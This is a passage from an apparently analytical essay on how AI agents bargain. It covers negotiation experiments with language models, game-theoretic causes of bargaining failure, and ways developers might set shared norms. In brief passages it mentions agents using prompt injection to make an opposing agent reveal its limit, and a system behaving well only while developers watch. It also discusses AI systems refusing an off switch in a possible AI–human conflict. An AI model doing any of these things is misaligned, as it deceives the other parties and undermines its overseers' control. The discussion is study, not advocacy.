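Full disclosure removes the private information that prevents efficient trade in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, but these agents still play a Nash demand game. Even if both know that the buyer would pay up to $90 and that the seller's cost is $30, the buyer may bid $40 while the seller asks for $80, so no trade occurs. The agents couldn't talk or revise their prices, so the result may be less relevant to negotiations in which agents can make several offers.

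Some failures result from slow responses rather than strategy. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a market that mixed language models with rule-based, optimising and trained negotiators. A language model that did not respond within 90 seconds could try again, but it forfeited the day's negotiation if it ran out of retries.

### Deals that are worse than no deal

An agent that agrees to everything never reaches an impasse, but it will accept some deals that lose money. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The figure was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest.

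Bergemann and colleagues included cases where the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the right outcome was no deal. They report that even leading models sometimes accept a loss, or fail to walk away when no price would suit both sides. They blame training that rewards models for being fluent and agreeable.

Further training can make models better or worse at bargaining, depending on what it rewards. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to imitate artificially generated negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. The models then practised against a fixed opponent and were rewarded for their results, which restored the rate of agreement but lost some of the improvement in their share.

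The reward caused the trouble in the second stage because it treated sensibly walking away the same as accepting a bad deal. Bergemann and colleagues suggest penalising deals that lose money, using a wider range of opponents, and teaching a model to respect its limits before rewarding it for larger gains.

Simple software can catch many of these mistakes. If a buyer's limit is $50, a program can block any deal above $50, even if the language model accepts it. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. The check is harder to design for a contract whose profit depends on future demand, and it works only if the limit is right.

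### Delay

Liang and Xu compared the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best reply at every stage, given its beliefs, which it updates based on the other side's actions. Talks would last 1.25 rounds on average in this equilibrium, but the models took 2.98.

Before losses from delay, the agents obtained 95.4% of the gains possible with full information. Delay then destroyed an amount equal to 21–34% of those gains, depending on how patient the agents were assumed to be. The strongest models took longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds compared with 2.75) but found better contracts, obtaining 98.9% of the possible gains before delay, compared with 91.0%. Liang and Xu think that the stronger models use rejected proposals to search for a better contract, while the weaker ones accept a rough first offer.

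How much this delay matters depends on how long a round takes. Liang and Xu describe their discounting as a stress test, not an estimate of what time is worth. Two extra rounds between programs may take a few seconds and make almost no difference to their owners, but the loss could be real if a manager had to approve each offer or if the goods would spoil. Negotiations may also run longer when delay carries no penalty. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompts, the negotiations took more rounds.

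### Gains that nobody gets

Agents can agree quickly and still miss a better deal. In another test by Erdogan and colleagues, two agents each owned more of one resource but preferred the one the other agent had more of. They could exchange up to eight messages. Each model played against a copy of itself in 90 markets, first knowing only how the other side ranked the two resources, then knowing the exact values the other side placed on them.

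| Model | Share of possible gains when agents know the ranking | Share when they know exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

The two models that did best when given only the ranking made worse trades when given more detail. The extra detail helped the other two, which had more room to improve.

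Knowing more can reduce the agents' total gain. Suppose agents A and B each have two units of the resource they want less, and a unit is worth 1 to the agent that has it and 3 to the other. If they swap two units for two, each gains 4, for a total of 8. If A gives only one unit in return for two, A gains 5 and B gains 1, for a total of 6. B still prefers this to no deal, and if A knows B's exact values, it can work out that B should accept. Something similar happened in one negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5. They swapped two units for two when they knew only the ranking, but when they knew the exact values, one agent gave one unit and received two, so they obtained only 75% of the possible gains.

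Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it increases the proposer's gain but reduces both the other side's gain and the total. Several models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, made more of these offers when they knew exact values. This error differs from the fixed-pie belief that leads people to miss trades, because an agent making an extractive offer may know that a larger total is available. If the agents could also pay each other money, one could accept the deal with the larger total and ask the other for a payment, which would not reduce the total.

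The best offers agents make can also differ in quality from the deals they reach. Erdogan and colleagues recorded both for each negotiation, counting only offers that would benefit both sides. Full information often widened the gap between the two. When Grok 4.7 agents bargained over a price with exact values known, their best offers were more balanced than with less information, but their outcomes were much less balanced.

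### Unequal shares

The rate of agreement is a poor measure of how well an agent represents its owner. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, a test designed to measure what that rate misses. The researchers gave 13 agents the same 1,800 price negotiations against a simulated opponent. They knew the opponent's limit, urgency and style, as well as the rules that determined its offers, but the agents had to infer these from its prices and messages.

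An agent's average share of the gains is its rate of agreement multiplied by its average share when it agrees. An agent that always reaches a deal but gets 30% of the gains averages 30%, while one that reaches a deal 80% of the time and gets 60% when it does averages 48%. Zhang and colleagues found that leading models had nearly perfect rates of agreement but differed in how much of the gains they claimed, how well they read their opponents and whether they followed the rules.

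The test can also show why an agent falls short. Suppose an agent earns $40 on average, and the best possible strategy against this opponent earns $60. The researchers can tell the agent exactly how likely each type of opponent is, given what it has seen so far. If it then earns $48, poor inference was costing it $8. If it earns $53 when told the opponent's actual type, another $5 was due to uncertainty that reasoning could not have removed. The remaining $7 comes from failing to use correct information well.

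Liang and Xu found that a model's maker was a better predictor than its general ability of which side would get the larger share. When copies of one model bargained with each other, the buyer got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When models from two companies swapped the roles of buyer and seller, the division changed by 7–18 percentage points. Ability mattered more among models from the same company. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains, and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%.

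The patience stated in the prompts had a much larger effect on the division, as Rubinstein's model predicts. It accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that Liang and Xu's design could explain. An owner could therefore tell an agent to act as though delay mattered less than it really does. But both agents in the experiment knew the stated figures. In a real negotiation, the other side would have good reason to doubt a claim to be patient.

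### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents on real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee's agent then had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

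The agents listed more than 500 items, but nobody knows how many of the unsold ones had a willing buyer, so we can't tell how many good deals the agents missed.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and honoured the deals from only one of them. All the agents in that version used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In two of the others, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

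People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku in the mixed markets. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are more than 10% of the average price, which was $20.05. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic cautions it may have overestimated the advantage if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

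The employees didn't seem to notice a difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they compared the results without knowing which model was which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. This gap could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus.

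Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether its items sold or on the prices it got. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. The results of Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that instructions matter more than this finding implies. They used the same model for every agent, so differences in performance had to come from the instructions or from chance. They also had far more negotiations, which made small effects easier to detect.

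### What an agent doesn't know about its user

Bargaining theory assumes that a bargainer knows its own utilities. A program bargaining for a person has to learn that person's preferences, and if it has misjudged them, it can bargain perfectly and still get the wrong thing. In Project Deal, one employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had worked from an interview of less than ten minutes and could not ask him about the purchase.

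Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tried to separate these losses from losses in trading. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each employee also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check how well the agent understood their taste.

An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Anthropic nevertheless calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

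Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users. Anthropic also repeated the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

A program's mistake about its own user's preferences can also hurt the other side. In the earlier example with two resources, A and B each got 8 when A took the processor time and B took the storage. Suppose A's program mistakenly treats storage as A's main priority. Both programs would then bargain mainly for storage and find no useful trade, so they might split each resource equally. A and B would get 5 each instead of 8, even though neither program bargained badly. A longer interview with A, or a single question before closing the deal, might prevent this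 loss, but better negotiating skill would not.

### Tests between copies of one model

Several of these results, including those from Erdogan and colleagues, come from a model bargaining with a copy of itself. Such tests can be misleading about how well the model negotiates. When two Qwen models bargained, the buyer got 70% of the gains, which could mean that Qwen is a strong buyer or that it is a weak seller. Liang and Xu could tell which only by pairing Qwen with other companies' models. Qwen's strongest model kept 27% when it sold to them, the lowest share of any seller in those pairings. Google's model kept 48% as a seller and got 67% as a buyer.

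Two copies of a model are also likely to have similar ideas about what is fair and when to give in, so their demands may be more compatible than those of unrelated agents. Stastny and colleagues found this with much simpler programs, which did far worse with partners that had learned a different principle. This could partly explain the high rates of agreement between copies of language models. Giving agents different instructions or using models of different sizes only partly solves the problem. All the agents in the competition held by Vaccaro and colleagues ran on one model, and both models in Project Deal came from Anthropic.

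TERMS-Bench tests agents against a simulated opponent rather than copies of themselves, but the opponent's rules are fixed. An agent that finds a weakness in those rules can keep exploiting it, whereas a real opponent might notice and adapt.

A model's copy may also be unusually easy to trust. Some agents in the 2025 competition tried prompt injection, sending messages with text designed to make the other agent follow new instructions, such as to reveal its limit. A developer who tests a model only against copies told to bargain honestly won't learn how it responds to such messages.

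## Would sufficiently capable agents always bargain efficiently?

More capable language models should avoid some of the failures seen in tests. A better negotiator wouldn't accept a contract that loses money, and it would notice when a swap could help both sides. It is harder to say whether agents much more capable than people or today's models would always bargain without waste.

One reason to think they would is that both agents gain by avoiding the waste of a bargaining failure. Capable agents would foresee that waste, and they would have remedies that people lack. They could exchange all the evidence behind their forecasts. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) describes two other remedies for artificial general intelligences (AGIs). An AGI could let its counterpart inspect a copy of it to see what commitments it has made. Two AGIs could also build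 a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, so that neither has to trust the other to keep it. If these remedies work, human strikes and wars are a poor guide to how such agents would behave.

### Why a fight leaves room for a deal

War raises the same puzzle, since it is costly for everyone and yet keeps happening. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what could stop rational states from agreeing on a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

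Suppose A and B can each use the machine for all 12 hours, and the whole machine is worth 1 to either of them. If they fight for it, A wins with probability 0.6, and the fight costs each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the machine, or between 6 and 8.4 hours. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs are c_A and c_B, the bargaining range runs from

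p − c_A to p + c_B.

The range is as wide as the two costs combined, so it exists whenever fighting is costly. Fearon's result also requires that the stakes be divisible and that neither side enjoy gambling. An agent that dislikes risk will accept even less to avoid a fight, which widens the range.

A complete explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides didn't agree on a split within the bargaining range. It isn't enough to say that both thought the war was worth the cost, or that no world government was there to stop them. Fearon found three logically sound explanations, though he thought one of them, indivisible stakes, was less convincing.

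### Hidden strength and hidden costs

Two sides may disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance at 0.8 and B puts A's chance at 0.4, A wants at least 0.7 of the machine and B wants at least 0.5, so no split satisfies both. But rational agents with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. A and B could therefore find a split they both accept by sharing what they know, so we still need to explain why they don't share it.

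Agents may not share their private information because each also wants a good deal. Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 1, and both know that A would win a fight with probability 0.6. Fighting would cost A 0.1. Only B knows its own cost, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 0.3. A makes one demand for a share of the prize, and B accepts or fights. B would always accept a demand of 0.6. If A demands 0.7, B fights whenever its cost is below 0.1, which happens a third of the time. A still does best to demand 0.7, because this gives it about 0.63 on average.

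B can't prevent this by announcing that it would fight. Fearon shows that in a simple model of this kind, announcements that cost nothing leave the risk of war unchanged, because B would make them whether or not they were true. A costly step, such as mobilising troops, is more believable but can itself make war more likely.

In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders took little notice, since they had expected Russia to bluster. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake by explaining how it planned to win, because revealing the plan would have made it less likely to work.

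Fearon suspected that limited reasoning may cause more disagreements about military strength than private information does. Rational leaders should lower their estimate of their chances of winning when the other side refuses to back down, but he knew of no clear case in which leaders had done so. More capable agents might avoid that mistake, but they would still have reasons to bluff.

### Deals that nobody can guarantee

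Two agents can also know everything about each other and still be unable to trust a deal. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A will attack unless it gets at least 0.65 of the machine, and B will attack unless A gets at most 0.55. No split removes the temptation to attack by surprise, even though both may prefer some peaceful split to an open fight. Expecting to meet again doesn't help if the loser won't survive to retaliate. Fearon thought first-strike advantages this large were rare among states, and that smaller ones mostly make war more likely by narrowing the range of splits both sides would accept.

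Shifting power causes a similar problem. Suppose A and B divide the machine's time every week, with a discount factor of 0.9, so all the weeks together are worth ten times the first. The winner of a fight keeps the machine for good, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this week and will be 0.9 from next week.

If B attacks now, it expects 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. If it waits, a fight will be worth only 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to it, so A can demand the whole machine from then on. The most A can offer B not to attack is all of this week's time, which is worth 1. B therefore attacks, and A expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If A could commit to taking only 60% every week, A would get 6 and B would get 4. In this model, B attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it fears a later attack by A.

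A could sometimes prevent the attack by giving up part of its new strength. This is harder when the thing they are dividing is a source of strength. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. A and B would be in a similar position if either could use extra hours on the machine to improve its own software before the next negotiation. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to break down in several such cases.

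Indivisible stakes are Fearon's third explanation. If only one agent can use the machine, no split falls within the range. Fearon doubts that this is often the real obstacle, because the parties can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell argues that even with indivisible stakes, some agreements are better for both sides than fighting. A lottery that gives A the machine 60% of the time is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. But if A loses the draw, it has nothing, and a fight would still be worth 0.5 to it, so the lottery works only if the loser is bound to accept the result.

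### Is the list complete?

Fearon assumed that agents coordinate on an efficient equilibrium if there is one. Clifton and colleagues assume only that each agent maximises its expected utility given its own beliefs, so bargaining can fail in more ways.

| Cause of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Private information that agents can't or won't disclose | A demands 0.7 without knowing how costly B would find a fight |
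| Inability to commit to a deal | B attacks before A becomes stronger |
| Indivisible stakes and no way to randomise | Only one agent can use the machine, and they can't draw lots |
| A wasteful equilibrium when a better one exists | Both demand all 12 hours because each expects the other to |
| Miscoordination | A and B make incompatible demands because each expects the other to ask for less |
| Fear that cooperation will be punished | A refuses to deal because it thinks B attacks agents that are willing to |

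Clifton and colleagues believe that this covers every way in which rational agents can reach an inefficient outcome, apart from a few implausible cases. Their informal argument starts with agents that have no private information. Adam Kalai and colleagues proved in 2010 that if such agents can make conditional commitments and randomise together, any efficient outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself alone can be an equilibrium. So if every equilibrium is inefficient, the agents must lack one of those abilities or have private information. If an efficient equilibrium exists and they still fail to reach an efficient outcome, they must be playing an inefficient equilibrium, or no equilibrium because at least one of them has misjudged what the other will do.

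The list may omit the cost of keeping the peace, which the lecture notes *The Causes of War* treat as a separate cause. If A and B both pay for guards every week, one expensive fight might cost less than guarding the machine forever. This arguably belongs under inability to commit, since they wouldn't need guards if they could bind themselves not to attack. The categories are broad enough to cover most such examples, which makes it more plausible that the list is complete. However, the list doesn't show how often each cause would arise.

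The list also leaves out agents that don't mind conflict. Clifton and colleagues think agents with nothing to lose from conflict are unlikely, but milder spite makes the other causes worse by narrowing the bargaining range. In the example where each side's cost of conflict is 0.1, the range disappears if each agent values a loss to the other as much as an equal gain for itself. Training that rewards agents for beating their opponents, instead of for doing well, could select for such preferences.

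### Trading proof for a promise

Agents that can prove what they know often have good reason to do so, but the proof can also reveal information that the other side can exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that could prove its army is strong by admitting foreign inspectors. The inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and their government could then attack there. The country may therefore refuse the inspection and end up in a war that proof of its strength would have prevented.

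DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can make disclosure conditional. Each agent chooses a commitment device, a rule that can respond to the other agent's rule. For example, B's device might commit B to reveal its private information and carry out its part of a particular deal if A's device is the one B expects, and otherwise to reveal nothing and punish A. A's device treats B the same way. If the deal requires A not to attack the weak point, B can safely prove its strength.

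They prove that, with these devices, a feasible outcome can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each agent, whatever its private information, at least the payoff that agent could expect while being punished. Efficient outcomes can meet this condition even in cases covered by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, because agents that prove their values don't have to be rewarded for honesty. If an hour is worth 40 cents to A and 60 cents to B, they can prove this and trade at 50 cents.

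The theorem assumes that the agents can verify what they are shown, that their commitments bind them, that they start from the same beliefs about how likely each type of agent is, and that both can see a trustworthy random signal. It doesn't require a mediator. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe these assumptions as an ideal that neither human institutions nor current AI systems can meet.

The devices in the theorem cooperate only with one exact counterpart, so a harmless difference in how B wrote its rule would lead to punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton also design a program that instead simulates the other program to see whether it cooperates. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, with A simulating B simulating A and so on, so each level of the simulation has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally. If that chance is 1%, an agent that tries to exploit it can gain at most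 about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. A smaller chance reduces this possible gain but makes the simulation longer. The program is sure to stop only once two levels in a row cooperate unconditionally, which at 1% takes about 10,000 levels on average.

Even with all these abilities, A and B can still fail, because an efficient equilibrium is only one of many. Suppose A's device is set to a split that gives A 0.69 of the machine, and B's is set to one that gives A 0.51. Both splits are efficient and within the bargaining range. But neither device recognises the other, so each punishes, and the agents may end up fighting. They no longer disagree about the facts, but they still have to coordinate on a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this and suggest that agents will need either to agree on a target split in advance or to be flexible about which one they accept.

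### Committing before the other side does

As in Schelling's account of bargaining, flexibility can be a disadvantage, because an agent that can't back down may get more from one that can. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could push even very capable agents to commit too early.

Suppose A can commit to demanding 0.65 of the machine, and B can commit to a split that leaves A with 0.55. If neither commits, A gets 0.6. If both commit, they fight, and A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.3. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. In the equilibrium where both are equally likely to commit, each commits half the time, so a quarter of negotiations end in a fight. If A instead demands 0.69 and B's split leaves A with 0.51, giving in gets an agent only 0.01 more than fighting. Each agent then commits 90% of the time, and they fight in 81% of negotiations.

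A could prevent the fight by waiting to see what B does, but it would have to settle for 0.55 if B had committed, so it may prefer to commit before finding out. Kokotajlo stresses that the race is about what each agent has learned when it commits, not about clock time. Both would be better off if they thought longer and learned more about each other first, but each gains by committing while it still knows little. In his example, two AGIs resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but one judges demands by Nash's rule and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so when they meet years later, they go to war.

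One reply is that a capable agent would refuse to reward this behaviour. If B knows that A will ignore any commitment B makes in order to exploit A, B gains nothing by rushing. This seems right when both agree on what counts as exploitation. If they don't, a policy of resisting exploitation is itself a commitment that may clash with the other side's. Kokotajlo also answers the objection that serious threats are rare among people, arguing that an AGI could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code and might have less reason to care about its reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is big, and describes his claims as "weakly held".

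Better ways of making commitments don't necessarily help agents bargain efficiently. Clifton and colleagues point out that agents will sometimes have to commit while unsure what others have committed to, however credible their own commitments are. They add that a modest increase in credibility could increase the total losses from conflict by encouraging agents to make more threats. They base this second claim partly on unpublished models, so it is hard to judge how generally it holds.

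### Is that the code you are running?

If A sends B its code, B still needs evidence that this code controls what A does. A could send honest code and run something different, or keep other copies that the deal doesn't bind. The copy B inspects might also behave better than the original if it realises it is being inspected. A trusted company that runs both agents could vouch for them, but the agents may not have such a third party to rely on.

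An agent that lets another inspect its code also risks revealing everything at once. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed box. The copies would read each other's code and report only what the commitment devices allow, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything more. The agents would still have to trust the box. If the agents are independently trained neural networks, their commitments may also be implicit in millions of numbers that another developer's system can't interpret.

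More intelligence might not solve this, since it helps agents hide information as well as uncover it. Clifton and colleagues also consider limits that no amount of skill would remove. A very complex agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that the only way to determine it is to simulate the agent in many situations, which takes a lot of computation. As agents become more capable, they may become harder to simulate as well as better at simulating others.

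Even if verification eventually becomes easy, AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. Until then, they might be little better than people at solving these problems. An agent that knows how to make itself more transparent may also delay doing so if the work takes time and a rival could use that time to get ahead.

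### Could AI and humanity avoid a war?

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict in which these remedies would be especially hard to use. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours and are about as powerful as humanity, since much weaker systems would pose little threat and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. He argues that war with such systems is a serious risk even if both sides act rationally.

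His first reason is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, and an AI system's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a probability of victory. But uncertainty alone doesn't eliminate the bargaining range. If both sides think they have an even chance of winning, they can still settle. Goldstein accepts this and gives separate reasons to expect disagreement. The two sides may analyse evidence differently, and people who think of AI systems as obedient tools may never consider that humans could lose.

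He also expects AI systems to keep gaining power, perhaps in sudden jumps, which gives humanity a reason to attack early and AI systems a reason to attack first. Compromise would be difficult because some of the things in dispute are sources of power. If humans let AI systems improve themselves a little, the systems become a little stronger, and if AI systems accept an off switch, they become weaker.

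Goldstein's third concern is how far a war would escalate. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each has its own to protect. AI systems may have neither, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Both sides might prefer a limited war but fail to find limits that each expects the other to respect.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more optimistic about such conflicts. It argues, partly from examples in the natural world, that powerful agents with different goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other, and that there is no reason to expect humans and AGI to be different. Goldstein agrees that most conflicts don't end in war, but he has given specific reasons why this one might, and a general pattern can't rebut them. For example, animals that leave each other alone rarely face a rival that might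 double its strength within a year.

An early agreement might do more to address shifting power. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which countries such as the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which will dominate. AI could help make the deal binding. A cautious country would prefer a guaranteed share to an even chance of everything or nothing. Such a deal works less well between humans and AI systems if both already expect the AI systems to become stronger, because the AI systems then have less reason to insure against losing. The parties must also be able to make the agreement binding before power shifts.

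### What greater capability would change

Sufficiently capable agents should avoid failures that come from poor reasoning, such as self-serving readings of the evidence, overlooked trades and deals that lose money. These failures are a large part of what goes wrong when people negotiate. To overcome failures caused by private information, agents also need a way to prove what they know to the other side and a way to stop the other side from misusing it. With both, they can reach deals that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem would otherwise rule out.

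Even then, they may only shift the dispute from the hours to the commitments that decide who gets them. More capable agents may find better procedures for choosing a split, but each would still prefer not to be the one that adjusts.

Some abilities could make bargaining failure more likely. An agent that can rewrite its own code can bind itself to a bad demand as easily as to a good treaty, and one that improves quickly gives its rivals a reason to attack early. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds several popular arguments for this overconfident. That seems a fair reading of the theory, which identifies abilities that would make efficient deals possible but doesn't guarantee that agents will acquire them before they can do serious harm, or that agents with those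 abilities will choose the same deal.

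## What could make bargaining failure between AI systems less likely?

Two capable systems may still insist on different deals if different companies built them. Torges, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, argues that developers are better placed to solve this problem than the systems are.

### Agreeing on norms early

Suppose two companies are building systems that will share a machine, and neither knows whether its system will be in A's position or B's. Under the egalitarian rule, its system would get nine hours in A's position or three in B's. Under the utilitarian rule, it would get four in A's or eight in B's. The average is six hours under either rule, so the companies have little reason to argue over which to use, and both want to avoid a clash that leaves the machine idle. Once they know their positions, A's developer will want the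 egalitarian rule and B's will want the utilitarian one.

Torges expects human psychology to help as well, because most people care more about averting a disaster than about increasing an already huge gain. But developers must not know whose system will have the stronger bargaining position. A company with the strongest model may expect its system to have more patience and better alternatives than rival systems, and so favour a norm that rewards bargaining power.

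Developers probably can't write a bargaining rule directly into a neural network, because whatever rule it follows is implicit in what it has learned. They could instead agree on parts of the training, such as the reward structure, the instructions for people who rate how a system negotiates, or written guidelines for high-stakes bargaining. They could also choose one welfare function and a policy for punishing departures from it. The best evidence that this would help comes from a study by Stastny and colleagues, in which very simple agents did much better with separately trained partners when both had the same welfare function.

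Companies could also adopt a norm by using the same intermediary. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration in which language models look for products but ordinary code sets the price. The code privately receives the buyer's maximum price and the seller's minimum, then applies Nash's rule. If a traveller will pay up to $1,000 for a trip and the seller needs at least $910, the price is $955. The company's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a later demonstration that uses the same approach between a personal agent and a hotel's agent.

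The two sides can't disagree about fairness here, but they still have private information. A traveller who claims a limit of $940 pays only $925, and one who claims $900 loses the trip. Because this is the split-the-difference procedure again, some worthwhile trades will still fail if owners misstate their limits.

### Why rivals might hold out

If developers do know which norm favours them, they face a version of the concert game, in which each prefers a different norm but either norm is better than a mismatch. Torges uses this as a toy model. When one developer is clearly ahead and deploys first, the other does best to adopt the leader's norm. In a close race, each may fix its norm before seeing the other's. Later releases give them another chance to choose the same norm, but also give each a reason to hold out for the one it prefers.

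Suppose a match is worth 3 per release to the developer whose norm prevails and 2 to the other, and a mismatch is worth nothing. With ten releases to come, a developer that adopts its rival's norm immediately gets 20. If it holds out for one release and the rival then gives in, it gets 27. If the rival doesn't give in and the developer does, the developer gets 18. Holding out is worthwhile if the rival has more than a 22% chance of giving in. Both developers can reason this way, and their systems remain incompatible as long as both hold out.

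Once developers agree on a shared norm, the agreement should be easy to keep, since a developer that returns to its own norm creates a mismatch and hurts itself. The agreement is less secure if the other systems are flexible, because a developer could then secretly train its system to ask for slightly more than the shared norm allows, and the others might accept.

The developers could avoid the problem by building one system together. Torges thinks this would be better for the world, especially in a close race, but expects it to cost more to govern than a shared standard. He knows of no case where organisations merged their projects to solve a similar coordination problem. The developers would still have to bargain over what the joint system should do, and competition law might restrict either a joint project or a shared standard.

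### Rewarding gains instead of wins

A shared norm does little to help systems that want each other to lose, and training can accidentally create that preference. Suppose A and B can each use all 12 hours, gain 1 per hour, and have split the hours equally. Each can also disrupt the other's jobs, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and the other's by 3.

| | B leaves A alone | B disrupts A |
|---|---|---|
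| A leaves B alone | 6, 6 | 3, 5 |
| A disrupts B | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |

An agent rewarded in training for its own score will leave the other agent alone, because disruption always lowers the disruptor's score by 1. An agent rewarded for outscoring the other will disrupt it, because disruption wins 5–3 against a peaceful opponent and turns a loss into a draw against a disruptive one. Two agents trained this second way end up with 2 each.

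Two agents that each care only about having more hours than the other have no reason to make a deal. To them, both getting nothing is as good as an equal split, and either would rather both get nothing than accept five hours out of 12, because the other would get seven. Milder spite still narrows the range of deals that both sides would accept.

Harming one opponent is less rewarding when training compares an agent with many others. Suppose training favours agents that score above the average of their rivals, and agent A can disrupt a rival so that A loses 1 point and the rival loses 3. With a single rival, A moves ahead by 2. With ten rivals, their average falls by only 0.3, so A falls behind by 0.7. Developers can remove the incentive altogether by rewarding each system only for its own gains.

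Developers may need to discourage a preference for winning from the start of training. A system could acquire this preference early and later behave well only because its developers are watching. Further training might then improve its behaviour without changing its preferences.

Making agents completely unwilling to accept a loss in order to harm the other side would also be a mistake. Refusing an unfair offer hurts both sides, but an agent that never refuses one is easy to exploit. Developers would have to discourage agents from causing harm for its own sake while preserving limited retaliation, and the two can look alike in a single negotiation.

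### Guidance about commitments

Overseers could tell a system not to make irrevocable demands before it has learned about the other side. They could also specify when it should ask a person first and what it should do if its commitments clash with someone else's.

At least one company, Anthropic, seems to be considering questions like these. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that it was consulting law firms (*Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals*). According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays the report, Anthropic wants to understand how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome, and is examining "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. It is also considering how often an agent should ask its user for guidance, and how an agent can judge other agents' reliability without becoming increasingly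 suspicious. The account comes from people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment.

Anthropic's book-swapping experiment gives some idea of how much agents lose by following considerate instructions. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to try to get everyone a book they liked. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from the company's cheapest model to the more powerful Opus helped it six times as much. But nobody had much to lose in a book swap, so considerate agents could lose more in a serious dispute.

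An overseer who forbids A to commit first can end up with a smaller share unless B's overseer does the same. This gives developers another reason to agree on guidance.

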